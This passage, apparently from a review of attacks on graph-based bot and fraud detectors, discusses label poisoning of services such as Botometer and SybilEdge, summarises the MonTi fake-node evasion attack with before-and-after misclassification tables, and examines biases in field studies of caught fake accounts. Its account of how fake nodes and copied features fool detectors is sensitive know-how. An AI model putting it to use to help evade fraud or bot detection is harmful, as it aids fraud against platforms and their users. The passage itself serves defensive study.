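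Services that take labels from volunteers could be more exposed to poisoning. Botometer's users submitted only 5,710 opinions on whether an account was a bot, a human or something in between. If an attacker added 58 false opinions, they would make up about 1% of the new total. Hubs might be better protected than other accounts if they attract several independent opinions, because honest opinions could outvote a false one.

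When Breuer and colleagues flipped up to 30% of SybilEdge's training labels at random, its AUC stayed above 0.80 for accounts that had sent more than 20 requests. This suggests that SybilEdge tolerates ordinary labelling errors, but it doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do by falsifying a few well-chosen labels. A false label on an account that had sent thousands of requests would affect the estimates for thousands of other users, though only slightly for those who receive many requests.

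### Simulated fraud gangs

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) simulates attacks on graph neural networks using real fraud data. Its attack, MonTi, adds fake nodes around a group of fraudulent ones so that a fraud detector classifies the whole group as honest. The paper tests MonTi on news articles linked by the users who shared them, on restaurant and hotel reviews from Yelp, and on medical insurance claims.

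The table shows the percentage of fraudulent target nodes that three specialised fraud detectors misclassified before and after the attack. The attacker developed the attack on a GCN and had no access to the detectors.

| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| Spam reviews | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| Insurance claims | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

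MonTi considers degree when it chooses which existing nodes to attach its fake nodes to, but it can learn either to favour hubs or to avoid them. On the fake-news data, the choice of candidate neighbours mattered less than the fake nodes' features. When Choi and colleagues picked the candidates at random from the targets' surroundings, the misclassification rates fell by only 0.5 to 4.6 points. When they gave the fake nodes random features copied from real ones, the rates fell by 11 to 18 points.

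Larger gangs appeared to do more damage. CARE-GNN's misclassification rate rose from 55.0% to 98.7% for the largest groups in the fake-news data, and from 48.0% to 58.7% for the smallest. Choi and colleagues measure a gang's size by counting its members and all their direct neighbours, so size depends heavily on degree. In one case, 35 fraudulent articles gave a size of 3,645. The attacker's budget also grows with this size, up to a limit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having well-connected members from that of having more fake nodes.

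MonTi is an evasion attack rather than a poisoning attack. Choi and colleagues chose to add nodes because altering existing links requires privileged access. Altering links between other people's accounts does require such access, but the Twitter results show that a hub's owner may voluntarily link to the attacker. The misclassification rates don't measure how easily an investigator would notice the added nodes.

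### Attackers missing from the record

Field studies can describe only the attackers that were caught, which may bias the results against finding successful attachments to hubs. Yang and colleagues' detector found about 100,000 fake accounts on Renren partly by their rejected friend requests, so it was more likely to miss fake accounts that popular users readily accepted. The Facebook tests of SybilEdge and PreAttacK counted a fake account as real if it had evaded the internal classifiers for months. Ghosh and colleagues included only suspended Twitter accounts that had posted a blacklisted link, which left out about 338,000 other suspended accounts and any spammers that Twitter had missed.

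The measurements of which users fake accounts approach are also old. Elmas's data are more recent, but they cover the accounts that people suspected, not those that bots tried to befriend. Elmas also notes that language models have made convincing fake accounts almost free to produce, so users may now reject them less often than Renren's users did.

Most of these attackers wanted an audience or more sales, and weren't trying to corrupt a model's training data. The fake clicks in online shops come closest to poisoning, because recommendation systems learn from clicks. None of these studies reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning the training data of a deployed graph neural network, and a company that discovered one might not make it public.
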